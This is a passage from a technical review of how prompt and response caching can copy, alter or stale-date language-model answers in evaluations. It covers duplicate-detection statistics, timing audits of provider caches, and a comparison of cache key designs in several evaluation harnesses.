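These papers describe one company's system and are not evidence that major providers do the same. Norgren writes that vLLM and SGLang, the two programs in the comparison, have no such response cache, and leaves the cache out of the main speed tests so that they measure only new work. A harness normally receives only the response, so an evaluator using an outside service may have to test whether that service replays answers.

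### Prefix caching changes answers instead of copying them

With a prefix cache, the model still generates a new answer. The stored numbers it reuses should match what the server would otherwise recompute, but they can differ slightly because computers round as they add, and the order of addition affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that reuses stored work processes the prompt in different-sized pieces, which can change the order of its additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model outputs.

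*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how often this happens. In the main test, a model completed 80 episodes, each with several user requests, simulated tools and about ten calls to the server. To remove other sources of variation, Patodiya used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and sent one request at a time so that the server never processed two together. Each run had two versions, intended to differ only in whether the server could reuse stored prefixes.

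Without prefix reuse, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. Every one of 277,280 tokens was the same, as was the probability the model gave it. Turning on prefix reuse changed many episodes. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Patodiya stored the model's weights at four levels of precision and averaged the results over ten random orders of the episodes:

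| Precision of the weights | Episodes changed by prefix reuse |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% |

Lower precision probably has this effect by making the numerical differences larger, rather than by creating more near-ties between tokens. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common at 3-bit as at 16-bit, but prefix reuse changed the gap between the top two tokens by 4.9 times as much. Patodiya then converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, keeping their rounded values but using 16-bit arithmetic. The share of changed episodes fell to 33.4%, about the same as for the original 16-bit model. The arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for compressed weights therefore seems to cause most of the increase, and other programs may behave differently.

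An episode counts as changed if even one token differs, so these figures don't measure lost accuracy. The models solved too few of the agent tasks to show whether accuracy changed there, so Patodiya tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across 1,300 comparisons, prefix reuse turned 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong. The net gain was 0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 1.15, so there was no detectable change in accuracy. The first scorer had rejected many correct answers because of their format, which made changes in correctness look about four times as common. Patodiya fixed this by rescoring the stored responses.

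Verma (2026) found similar results with vLLM in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. Turning on prefix caching changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers to GSM8K problems, depending on the model. The average change in accuracy ranged from −0.1 to 0.9 points, which was small compared with the variation between groups of questions. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, but a similar share went from wrong to right.

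The evidence is mixed. Patodiya and Verma cite an earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu, which found that prefix caching had a consistent effect on accuracy in most of its tests, and a user's report to vLLM's developers that accuracy fell from about 78% to 60%. The earlier study used different models and questions and didn't check whether each method gave the same answers when repeated. Patodiya and Verma tested only a few fairly small models, so prefix caching could still affect accuracy in other systems.

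An answer can depend on what the server did earlier, which is the main problem for comparisons. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores the state of whole conversations. Repeating a run with prefix reuse changed only 1 of 80 episodes in the 4-bit model with this cache off, but 31 with it on. When Patodiya restored the same stored state before each repeat, the answers matched exactly, so the server was not behaving randomly. If an evaluator tests two prompts at different times on a shared server, other people's requests in between can affect the results.

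Attempts to clear the stored state can also fail. In Patodiya's tests, llama.cpp's command for erasing its cache reported success but left the stored state in place. The server's counts of reused tokens showed this, so Patodiya instead used a setting that makes the server process the whole prompt again.

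## How can reuse be detected?

Two saved answers with identical text are the most direct evidence of reuse. How much a match proves depends on how often two fresh answers would match by chance, which an evaluator can calculate or measure. Logs, bills and response times provide further evidence, and an evaluator can also test a cache directly.

### How often fresh answers match

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a configuration answers a question with exactly the text $y$. Two independent answers both have that text with probability $p(y)^2$, so the chance that they match on any text is

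$$C = \sum_y p(y)^2.$$

Suppose the model answers the password question with one word and picks Argon2, bcrypt and MD5 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then $C$ is 0.38, and five independent answers would all match about 3.4% of the time. In a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, about 34 would have five identical answers even without reuse.

Longer answers match only if every token matches. Suppose that, as long as two answers have been the same so far, their next tokens match with probability 0.9. This is roughly what happens if the model gives its favorite token a 95% probability at each step. If the chance is the same at every position, two 200-token answers match with probability

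$$0.9^{200} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}.$$

Five answers to each of 1,000 questions form 10,000 same-question pairs, with 0.000007 matches expected by chance. Even one match would be strong evidence that the two answers share a source.

This calculation is very sensitive to the per-token figure. At 0.99 instead of 0.9, two 200-token answers match 13% of the time, so routine code or a standard solution to a mathematics problem could easily appear twice by chance. It is therefore safer to measure the match rate than to assume it. The evaluator turns the cache off, gives each request its own seed, and collects $k$ answers to a question. If $c_y$ of them have the text $y$, the estimate is

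$$\hat{C} = \frac{\sum_y c_y(c_y - 1)}{k(k-1)},$$

which is the proportion of pairs that match. For example, if five answers recommend Argon2 twice, bcrypt twice and MD5 once, two of the ten pairs match and the estimate is 0.2.

### Screening saved outputs

A screen for duplicates needs only the saved outputs and these expected rates:

```
hash every raw output
for each question:
    count matching pairs within each configuration
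    count matching pairs between configurations
    compare both counts with the rate for fresh answers
count texts that appear under more than one question
```

A program can check millions of outputs quickly by comparing hashes. It should hash the raw output, not the answer the harness extracts from it, because fresh runs often reach the same answer in different words. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) repeatedly sent models the same prompts about device documents. In one set of 1,128 pairs of runs with GPT-6 Astra, the model gave the same label in 94% of pairs but exactly the same output in only 2%. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) defines separate agreement rates for raw outputs (TARr@N) and extracted answers (TARa@N), where N is the number of runs.

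Matches between two configurations need a different comparison, because the configurations may simply behave alike. If the second configuration writes $y$ with probability $q(y)$, fresh answers from the two match with probability $\sum_y p(y)q(y)$. This has an upper limit:

$$\sum_y p(y)q(y) \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_y p(y)^2 + \sum_y q(y)^2\right).$$

The limit holds because $\sum_y (p(y)-q(y))^2$ cannot be negative. Fresh answers from two configurations therefore can't match each other more often, on average, than answers from the same configuration do. If replicates from each of two prompts match 2% of the time, but 40% of the first prompt's answers also appear under the second, the prompts' similarity can't explain the overlap. The comparison works only if the replicates are fresh, since copied replicates would match 100% of the time and make the limit too high to rule anything out.

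The same rates give an estimate of how much reuse occurred. If a fraction $h$ of the pairs are copies and the rest match by chance with probability $C$, the observed match rate is $M = h + (1-h)C$, so

$$h = \frac{M - C}{1 - C}.$$

If 69% of pairs match on one-word questions where the evaluator expected 38%, about half of the pairs are copies. With short answers, an error of a few points in the expected match rate, $C$, could falsely suggest a small amount of reuse or hide it, so it is usually better to set short answers aside and screen the long ones.

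The evaluator should also exclude answers from greedy decoding, because exact matches between them are normal on some servers and unusual on others. On a server the evaluator controls, these answers can repeat exactly, as they did in *Same Request, Different Answer* with prefix reuse off. Hosted services are less consistent. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* tested settings that should have made the output repeatable, and no model gave the same outputs every time on every task.

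Judge models often produce short verdicts with greedy decoding. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times per item at temperature 0 on the same cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Because some of Haiku's verdicts changed, a cache can't have supplied all of them, though an evaluator who expected every judge to vary as much as Sonnet might suspect caching.

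Exact matching also misses near-copies, and it doesn't show whether a match came from a cache or from a shared seed.

### Logs and bills

Records of the model calls can help to identify the cause, if the harness saved them.

| Record | Sign of reuse | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's response ID | Two answers have the same ID | A server-side cache may issue a new ID each time |
| Time of generation | The answer is older than the run | The harness may record when it read the answer instead |
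| Billed output tokens | The bill covers fewer tokens than the saved answers contain | Retries and hidden reasoning add tokens to the bill |
| Latency | A long answer arrives almost instantly | A cache may store the original latency with the answer |
| Hit count | There are more hits than the evaluator planned | The harness can't count hits in someone else's cache |

The bill is especially useful because the provider produces it independently of the harness. Suppose a run has 1,000 questions with five replicates each, and the saved answers average 200 tokens, for a total of a million output tokens. If the provider billed for only 200,000, about four fifths of the answers didn't come from billed calls. But a bill for a million tokens doesn't prove that every answer was fresh. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that some services charged for about 40 to 60 output tokens when the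 visible answer was one word. Hidden tokens like these could offset the tokens missing from the bill because the harness never sent some calls.

The number of cached *input* tokens on a bill does not show how many answers were reused. In the 1,128 pairs of GPT-6 Astra runs, both calls in each pair had reported cached input tokens, yet the outputs differed in 98% of the pairs.

Evaluators can use a log of requests to find outdated answers that a duplicate screen can't detect. If the harness saves a hash of the complete request with each answer, the evaluator can check whether that hash matches the request the current run meant to send. Kirichenko ran a similar check on the stored text analyses and confirmed that the text behind each analysis matched the recorded version for all 1,916 documents.

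Without such a record, the question may be impossible to answer. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of models that imitate users, used stored answers from eight models. The records for one model, MiMo, indicate that its reasoning mode was on, but the collection program turns that mode off by default. The researchers had not saved the program's launch options, so they could not tell whether the mode was on for any individual answer. Only two of the eight models returned a version name with their answers, so for the other six the researchers had to rely on the model name they had requested and the collection dates.

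### Looking for a cache on someone else's server

Providers usually keep their logs private, so an outside evaluator has to infer from the responses whether the server replays answers. Bruckner did this in a study on identifying models by their answers to one-word requests, such as naming a random number, color or city. The study covered 165 models and used ten tasks in four languages. For most models, Bruckner sent each request 30 times at temperature 1 and recorded the text, latency, time, provider and token counts of every response.

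If a server replayed cached answers, repeated requests would return identical answers, and these would arrive unusually fast and at a steady speed. Identical answers alone are weak evidence of caching, because many models strongly favor one answer. In 2,040 combinations of model, task and language, about a third of the total, every answer was the same. Bruckner then looked for combinations in which the median latency was also less than half of that model's usual median, and found 14. Their responses took ordinary fractions of a second, which Bruckner attributes to changes in the providers' workload, and none were close to instant. The screen therefore found no sign of a response cache.

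This screen could miss some caches. A stored answer still has to travel over the network, and generating one word takes little time. If a normal response takes 0.6 seconds, of which 0.4 is network delay, a replayed one would take at least 0.4 seconds, which is above the 0.3-second threshold. If the server replayed answers to all of a model's requests, the model's usual latency would fall too, and no single combination would stand out. Bruckner also sent the requests in random order, so a cache that kept answers for only a few seconds might have discarded each one before its request came again. The result is good evidence against obvious, long-lived replay, but weaker evidence against other kinds.

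In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter timing test, mainly to find out whether one customer could learn about another's prompts. To produce a likely cache hit, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times and then timed one more request. To produce a miss, they timed a new random prompt. They limited each response to one token so the time reflected how quickly the server started answering.

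They collected 250 times of each kind in random order and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible time $t$, the test compares the proportion of likely hits that finished by $t$ with the proportion of misses that did, and takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right].$$

Without caching, both groups should have the same distribution of times and $D$ should be small. The researchers required a p-value below $10^{-8}$, which, with these sample sizes, means a gap of roughly 27 percentage points. In September and October 2024, they detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and at 7 of these, one customer's request could speed up another's. At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after the researchers told them.

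These results don't show that any provider was storing answers. When the two prompts were identical, either a prefix cache or a response cache could have made the second request faster. But the researchers also tested pairs of prompts that shared only their first 95%. A prefix cache would speed up the second request in such a pair, but a response cache that required an exact match would not. Every service that was faster with identical prompts was also faster with these, so prefix caching is enough to explain the results. For one OpenAI service, which converts text to numbers, the researchers also confirmed that changing the end of the text changed the output, so the service was not returning a stored result for a similar text.

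A negative result does not rule out a cache either. DeepSeek's token counts confirmed that its prefix cache was working, but the researchers could not detect it from the timing. With very short prompts, detection was no better than guessing. They also point out that a provider could delay cache hits to make them look like misses. When a provider reports cached tokens, those counts can be better evidence than timing. *KeyPooling* (2026), a later audit of services that pass requests on to model providers, used such counts. Its controls included new prompts, repeated prompts from the same customer, and records to rule out replayed responses. If a check failed, the audit reported the result as inconclusive.

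An evaluator looking for stored answers could adapt the timing test by requesting long responses, since a prefix cache doesn't speed up generation. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes about 10 seconds to generate, while a server could send a stored copy in less than one. If a repeated request returns an identical answer that quickly at temperature 1, replay is a likely explanation. The speed also helps distinguish replay from a shared seed, which would produce the same text at normal speed.

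### An A/A test that expects disagreement

Tests of the evaluator's own harness can be more conclusive, because the evaluator knows what result to expect. An A/A test runs one configuration twice under two names. Evaluators often use it to check for false differences, and count close scores as a pass. This criterion can't detect reuse, because the scores will also be close if a cache returns the same answers to both runs.

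To detect reuse, the evaluator also has to calculate how much the runs *should* disagree. If a configuration gets question $i$ right with probability $x_i$, two fresh answers receive different marks with probability $2x_i(1-x_i)$. The expected number of disagreements is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n 2x_i(1-x_i).$$

On a constructed benchmark of 200 questions whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this gives about 67 disagreements, and 95% of tests would have between about 54 and 80. Zero disagreements would mean that the runs shared all their answers. If they shared half, the expected number would be 33, which is still far below that range. But if they shared a tenth, the expected number would be 60, which is within it.

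Comparing the text of the answers would catch the smaller fault. If the answers are long enough that they almost never match by chance, sharing a tenth of them produces 20 exact matches where the evaluator expects none. The evaluator should estimate the $x_i$ from earlier runs with the cache off, because copied answers would make the expected disagreement too low.

An A/A test can detect that the cache key is missing a draw field, such as a run identifier. It can't detect a missing model name, prompt or token limit, because these are the same in both runs. It can also miss outputs shared between real configurations if run names change the cache key in the test but not in ordinary experiments.

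### Twenty random numbers

A quicker test is to ask the model twenty times through the harness for a random number between 1 and 1,000, at temperature 1 and otherwise with the settings of a normal run. If a prompt-only cache is on and the requests are sent one at a time, all twenty answers will be the same. Twenty truly random numbers would almost never all match, although they would include at least one repeat about 17% of the time.

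However, language models are poor random number generators. When Bruckner asked Qwen3-Max for a number between 1 and 100, it answered 42 all 30 times. Across all the one-word tasks, the most common answer typically had a 71% share. At that rate, twenty fresh answers would all match about once in a thousand tests, but with a 95% share they would match 36% of the time. The evaluator should therefore first check that the model's answers vary with the cache off. If they don't, the evaluator can ask for a short invented story, which gives the model more ways to vary.

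One set of twenty answers is not enough to detect reuse, because a cache such as Inspect's can allow fresh answers for twenty epochs in one run and then repeat them all in the next. Dai and colleagues describe a cache that stores a list of answers to one prompt, such as 2, 68, 109 and 12. If a later run read the list from the beginning, it would receive the same varied answers in the same order. The evaluator should run the test twice and compare the two lists.

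A scripted substitute for the model avoids the problem of favorite numbers. It can return 1 on the first call, 2 on the second, and so on, while counting the calls. If the harness requests twenty replicates and receives twenty 1s after one call, it must have reused the answer. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) used this approach to test a cache for tools that agents call during training. It also blocked outside network access so that nothing else could supply a result. With a shared cache, only one call to each of two actions reached the scripted tool. The cache appeared to work correctly when the tool always gave the same output, but it kept returning the first result when the output was meant to vary.

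A scripted model tests only the harness, not the real provider's server, so it can't show whether that server replays answers or starts every request from the same seed.

### Changing one setting

To find settings missing from the cache key, the evaluator runs one question, changes a single setting that could affect the answer, and runs the question again. The second request should be a cache miss. The evaluator repeats this test for the model, system prompt, tools, temperature, top-p, token limit and any other setting under comparison.

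Mitra's framework has a replay mode that can make this test free. The mode reads only stored answers and reports an error if one is missing. An evaluator could cache the answers to a few questions, change one setting, and rerun the questions in replay mode. An error would mean the setting is part of the key. Changing the temperature should cause an error, but changing top-p, which the documented key omits, should not.

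The test would also reveal an easily overlooked rule in the speed-measuring system from *Inference Validation for Regulated AI*. Users who change the model server's configuration must also give the run a new experiment name, because the system records the detailed configuration beside each result but doesn't compare it before reusing the result. If they forget, the system can return measurements from the old configuration, although the saved record would let them discover the mistake later.

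If the harness does not report cache hits and misses, the evaluator can test for reuse by changing the prompt in a way that shows in the answers. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to end every answer with "blue" in the first run and "green" in the second. If the second run's answers all end with "blue", the cache has reused the first run's answers despite the new system prompt.

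This test covers only the settings that an evaluator thinks to change and is able to change. For example, an evaluator can't make a provider move an alias to a new model version. The test also can't detect a missing field that identifies the draw, such as the replicate number.

### Running again with an empty cache

Rerunning an evaluation with an empty cache can show whether old answers affected the result. The evaluator has to rerun both configurations, or at least a random sample of questions from each. In the earlier example of an outdated baseline, rerunning only the new prompt would not reveal the problem, because its answers were already fresh.

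Pointing the harness to a new, empty cache location is safer than relying on a command to delete the old cache. The evaluator should also turn off lookup during the run. Otherwise the first replicate will fill the new cache and the other four may reuse its outputs, as before. Mitra's framework has a write-only mode that always calls the model and saves the new answers.

If a score changes when an evaluation is rerun without the cache, the cache may not be the cause, since the provider may have updated the model and two fresh runs differ by chance anyway. The score can also stay the same when the original comparison was unsound, because copied replicates don't bias the average. Comparing the texts as well as the scores helps with both problems.

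### A fault that left its trace in the timing

Researchers can sometimes find signs of a cache fault even when the original system no longer exists and only its data remain. One example is an archive of more than 32,000 A/B tests from the media company Upworthy, which showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Matias, a researcher at Cornell University, published the archive in 2021 with Marianne Aubin Le Quéré and Kevin Munger.

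Other researchers later noticed that some headlines had received many more or fewer views than random assignment would explain. If 10,000 visitors are split at random between two headlines, each headline should nearly always receive between about 4,900 and 5,100 views. A larger imbalance, called a *sample ratio mismatch*, suggests a fault in the assignment but doesn't identify the cause.

When Matias and colleagues plotted the imbalances, they found that the problem lasted from June 2013 to January 2014. The size of the imbalance also depended on the hour when Upworthy published the article. The company's former engineers could not name a code change that would explain this, but they suggested that the cause was the cache Upworthy used to handle bursts of visitors, which Cloudflare ran. If the cache stored one version of a page, every visitor would have seen the same headline until that copy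 expired and another version replaced it. The split between headlines would then depend on when the article appeared relative to the cache's expiry time, which fits the pattern in the data.

The fault affected how visitors were assigned to groups. It did not reuse measured responses, because each visitor still made their own decision to click. The researchers consider the explanation likely, but it remains unproven. They marked the experiments from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014, about 22% of the archive, as unreliable for studying cause and effect. Seven teams had published cause-and-effect research using the archive, and none of their findings changed materially when they left those experiments out.

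Earlier checks of Upworthy's assignment code missed the problem because the cache belonged to another company and was not in that code. Evaluators of language models can look for a cache in the results instead, by plotting duplicate answers against the time of each request. Duplicates that begin exactly when a run resumed, or stop exactly one week after an earlier run, would point to a cache even if no one had kept its settings.

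### Published corrections

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a correction showing that reused answers changed the conclusion of a language model comparison. The lmms-eval developers did not identify any results affected by their cache bug.

In the closest case, Li (2026) found a small discrepancy before publishing the final results of *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. One experiment tested whether judge models were more likely to accept faulty code if they saw a message from the agent that wrote it. Three judges each received prompts with the agent's message, prompts with a placebo, and control prompts, for 18,900 requests in all. When Li repeated the analysis using only cached answers, four vote totals changed by one. Some prompts with the agent's message had the same cache key as placebo prompts.

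The original requests had probably received different verdicts, but the cache could keep only one, so the replay used that one for both. Li changed how the program merged results, made it reject conflicting ones, and regenerated the final results from the stored answers. There was still no evidence that the agent's message made judges more lenient. The replay was a useful test because a complete cache should reproduce the original totals exactly.

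Another correction involved duplicated answers that came from a source dataset rather than a faulty key. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) studied caches that reuse an answer when a new question has a similar meaning to an old one. The researchers took 150,000 answers from another project's dataset, believing that a Llama model had written them, but every answer was the same placeholder, a note that the benchmark did not need one. They generated real answers for the 103,188 records used in their experiment, reran the analysis and replaced the affected results. Counting the distinct answers in the original file would have revealed the problem, because there was only one.

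## How do current cache designs keep draws apart?

The text of a request doesn't show whether the evaluator wants a stored answer or a new one, so a cache needs another rule. Developers have built four main designs. A *bypass* cache stores only answers that should be the same every time and sends every randomly sampled request to the model. A cache with *numbered draws* adds the replicate number to the key. A third design keeps a list of answers for each request and uses named groups, called *namespaces*, to control which parts of an experiment may share them. The fourth lets the programmer declare, for each part of a program, whether repeated requests should get repeated or independent answers.

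A small experiment shows how the designs differ. Two configurations answer the password question at temperature 0.7, with three replicates each. Configuration A submits the model's first answer. Configuration B starts with exactly the same request, then sends a second one that asks the model to check and revise what it wrote. The experiment therefore contains six identical first requests. Each number in the table stands for one answer that the model generated separately, and A runs before B:

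| Design | A's first answers | B's first answers | Model calls | Model calls if the experiment runs again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Numbered draws, no configuration label | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Numbered draws, a label for each configuration | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Lists, a namespace for each configuration | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lists, one namespace for both | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 0 |
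| Declared intent, a wrapper for each configuration | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Declared intent, one wrapper for both | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 0 |

In a cache with numbered draws, giving each configuration its own label keeps their answers separate, but in a cache with lists, giving each configuration its own namespace makes the configurations share answers. An evaluator who switches tools could easily confuse the two effects.

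Sharing the first answers is a valid form of coupling here. Suppose the first answer is right 60% of the time, and the revision corrects 25% of the wrong answers but makes 5% of the right ones wrong. B is then right 67% of the time. The difference between A and B on one replicate has a variance of 0.125 with shared first answers and 0.461 with separate ones, so separate answers require about 3.7 times as many replicates for the same precision.

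### Storing only repeatable answers

The developers of lmms-eval deleted the cache that had copied replicates and then built a bypass cache. According to the documentation, a request skips the new cache if its temperature is above 0, it turns on the `do_sample` setting, or it asks for several candidate answers at once. All six first requests in the experiment would therefore reach the model.

For the remaining requests, the key is a hash of these fields:

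```
version of the cache format
request type (written answer or log-likelihood)
task name
document ID
number of the answer option, for multiple-choice questions
generation settings
content hash (log-likelihood requests only)
hash of the task's configuration file
```

The key includes twelve generation settings. Five affect how the model picks each token: the temperature, top-p, top-k (which limits the choice to the *k* most probable tokens), the switch for random sampling, and a repetition penalty. Three determine where an answer ends: the token limit, which is listed under two names, and the text that tells the model to stop. The other four set how many candidate answers the model explores or returns. The list leaves out several settings that many model servers accept. Some of these omissions are harmless because the cache stores only greedy answers, in which the model always picks the most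 probable token. A sampling seed has no effect on such answers, and neither does `min_p`, which excludes tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one.

Frequency and presence penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the answer, so they can change which token greedy decoding picks. If an evaluator tests whether a frequency penalty stops a model from repeating itself by running it with and without the penalty, both times with greedy decoding, the documented key is the same for both runs. The second run would reuse the first run's answers, and the penalty would appear to have no effect.

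The key can also miss changes in content, because for written answers it identifies the question by its ID and not by its text or image:

| Change between two greedy runs | Does the documented key change? |
|---|---|
| Token limit | Yes |
| Task's configuration file | Yes |
| Frequency or presence penalty | No |
| Sharper image under the same document ID | No |
| System prompt set outside the task's configuration file | No |
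| Code of a function that builds the prompt | Unclear |
| Model | Unclear |

The documentation says that editing the function that builds the prompt changes the task's hash, but it defines that hash as covering the configuration file. If the file only names a function whose code is stored elsewhere, editing the code would leave the file unchanged.

It is also unclear whether the cache keeps different models apart. The key has no model field. According to the documentation, changing the model or its arguments creates a new directory with its own cache. But the recommended directory layout shows no such directory, and every finished run merges its answers into one shared file. The developers list a test that checks whether the cache keeps models apart, so the software may do this in a way the layout doesn't show. An evaluator can keep them apart either way by choosing a separate cache location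 for each model.

A bypass cache must also correctly identify which requests are random. The documented rule does this by checking the settings in the request. If a request sets no temperature and the provider's default is above 0, the rule would probably treat a random answer as repeatable and store it. Hosted models can also vary at temperature 0, and a stored answer hides that variation.

The cache does not store empty answers, so that a failed call doesn't become permanent. On a service whose answers vary, this can slightly favor the configuration that runs more often, because each rerun retries the blank answers, which may then come back correct, but leaves the stored correct answers unchanged.

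The main drawback of a bypass is that the cache never reuses random answers, even when the evaluator wants it to. If a run of 6,000 sampled requests crashes after 5,000, the cache can't supply those 5,000 responses when the run restarts. The harness logs every response, including sampled ones, so an evaluator could still recover the text and score it separately.

EleutherAI, the research group behind lm-evaluation-harness, also uses a bypass, but with a narrower rule. The source code of lm-evaluation-harness skips the lookup only if a request for a written answer has `do_sample` set to true. A temperature above 0 is not enough. Some model interfaces sample whenever the temperature is above 0, and with one of these the experiment could go wrong as follows:

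```
key = request type + prompt + generation settings
temperature = 0.7, do_sample not set

Run 1   A, replicates 1-3   all miss   writes answers 1, 2 and 3 under one key
Run 2   B, replicates 1-3   all hit    reads  answer 3 three times
```

As with lmms-eval's old cache, the first run looks normal because the program looks up all the requests before it calls the model. It then saves the three answers under the same key, so each one overwrites the previous one.

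When `do_sample` is true, the program warns that it won't cache the request, but it still saves the answer. This does no harm because any later request with the same key also has `do_sample` set to true, so it skips the cache lookup.

The cache key includes the whole prompt but not the model. A corrected question or a new system prompt therefore leads to a fresh answer. But the user chooses where the cache file is stored, and if two models use the same file, the second gets the first one's greedy answers wherever their prompts and settings match. The same applies to log-likelihood scores, which many multiple-choice benchmarks use. The maintainer's discussion of resuming left open what happens when a user changes something before restarting. Based on the source code, the harness generates new answers if the prompt or a generation setting has changed, but it can reuse the old ones if only the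 model has changed.

### Numbering the draws

Inspect's key combines the epoch number with the details of the request, so each replicate has its own stored answer. But nothing in the key, as the UK AI Security Institute documents it, identifies the task, the run or the configuration. In the experiment, B therefore receives A's first answers:

```
A   epoch 1   first request    miss   writes "Use Argon2."
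A   epoch 2   first request    miss   writes "Use bcrypt."
A   epoch 3   first request    miss   writes "Use MD5."
B   epoch 1   first request    hit    reads  "Use Argon2."
B   epoch 1   second request   miss   writes "Use Argon2 with a salt."
```

B's second request reaches the model because its messages contain the first answer, which gives the request a new key. If B sent the original request again in the same epoch, as a program might after a failed attempt, it would get the same answer.

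Evaluators can prevent both kinds of sharing with *scopes*, which are named labels that Inspect adds to the key. The documentation gives the example of a scope with the role "attacker" and the team "red". For a comparison, the labels could be:

```
A   scopes = {"configuration": "A", "run": "1"}
B   scopes = {"configuration": "B", "run": "1"}
```

The `configuration` label separates A from B, and the `run` label separates a repeated experiment from the original. A label for the attempt number would separate retries within an epoch. If an evaluator copies A's program to make B and forgets to change the `configuration` label, the two will again share answers, but only to identical requests, because the key also includes the model, messages and settings.

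The `per_epoch` option controls whether Inspect includes the epoch number in the key. If the evaluator sets it to false, all replicates share one cached answer. This suits a step that should stay constant, such as summarizing a long document that all the replicates then discuss. If the evaluator used this setting for the first request in the experiment, all six replicates would get the same answer.

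Inspect can store answers for seconds, years, or forever. A long lifetime is risky if the model name is an alias, so the documentation recommends dated names. In the experiment, suppose A runs on Monday, the provider updates the model on Wednesday, and B runs on Friday. With the default lifetime of one week, B reads cached first answers from the old version and gets its revisions from the new one. B's score would come from a mixture of two models, and part of the measured benefit of revising could come from the update.

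Other tools number their draws in similar ways. promptfoo used to turn its cache off whenever a user asked for repeats. According to its documentation, it now keeps a separate set of stored answers for each repeat number. Running the same test again replays those answers for up to 14 days by default, so users who want new ones must turn the cache off.

Stanford University's harness HELM has a text field, `random`, for keeping draws apart. HELM's *Model request API* says that otherwise identical requests should get different responses if their `random` values differ. Stanford NLP's list of HELM settings instead calls `random` a seed that guarantees reproducibility. Both descriptions would be accurate if the field is part of the cache key, because repeating a value would then return the stored answer, while a new value would generate a new answer. The documentation doesn't list the fields in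 the key, so an evaluator should test whether `random` is included. HELM also marks each result as cached or not and records when the request was made, which makes old answers easier to find.

HELM can also run several trials with different worked examples in the prompt. Because each trial has a different prompt, the cache keeps their answers separate without needing a number to tell them apart. But the variation between trials includes the effect of changing the examples as well as randomness in the answers.

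DSPy, a framework for building programs around language models, caches answers by default. Its key contains every argument of the request except credentials. Requests with different models or temperatures therefore have different keys, but three identical requests share one. According to an update to DSPy's docs, users can add a `rollout_id`, which DSPy includes in the key and records in the call history. The current DSPy cheatsheet adds that the temperature must be above 0. In the experiment, configurations A and B would share first answers if both used IDs 1 to 3. Using 1 to 3 for A and 4 to 6 for B would keep all six separate.

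DSPy also lets users write their own cache key. The example key in its tutorial contains only the messages, so when the tutorial sends the same question about the greatest volleyball player to two different models, the second call returns the first model's answer. The tutorial uses this to demonstrate custom keys, not to compare models, but an evaluator who copied the code into a benchmark would get a tie between any two models.

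Numbering draws is less simple than a rule that works automatically, because someone has to assign the numbers and decide which labels to add. Repeating an experiment with the same numbers also returns the cached outputs instead of new draws, so a careless second run can look like a perfect replication.

### Lists of answers with namespaces

A cache can avoid explicit numbers by storing a list of answers to each request and tracking how many each user has taken. *Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a cache of this kind for reasoning programs that call a model many times. Within a namespace, the cache never gives out the same stored answer twice. Different namespaces start from the beginning of the same list, so they share answers.

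Suppose three programs, each with its own namespace, send the same request:

| Step | From the cache | New from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 asks for three answers | None | 1, 2, 3 |
| Program 2 asks for two | 1, 2 | None |
| Program 3 asks for four | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Program 1 asks for two more | 4 | 5 |

Program 1 can use answer 4 because another program paid for it and program 1 has not seen it before. If namespace $k$ needs $n_k$ answers to a request, the model has to generate only

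$$\max_k n_k \quad \text{answers instead of} \quad \sum_k n_k.$$

Potamitis and colleagues wanted this sharing partly to make comparisons fairer. Many reasoning programs search a tree of possible steps and use a model to suggest what to try next at each point. One program might explore many branches a little way, while another follows a single branch to its end. Each program needs independent suggestions at each point, or it would never find a second branch. But if two programs get the same suggestions when they reach the same point, they search the same tree, so differences in their results reflect how they search.

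The researchers tested five such programs on five tasks: arithmetic puzzles, programming, questions that require several documents, science problems and writing sonnets. They used three models, mainly the small and cheap GPT-4.1 Nano, and ran the main experiments ten times. Many of the prompts were duplicates:

| Situation | Duplicate prompts | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| One program on its own | 52% | 21% |
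| Several programs compared | 60% | 36% |
| Variations of one program | 66% | 45% |

The savings are smaller than the share of duplicate prompts, partly because a repeated prompt in the same namespace still needs a new answer. The share of duplicates also depended heavily on the program. It was 91% in one program that plans by simulating the results of its actions, but only 26% in another that tried each problem just a few times.

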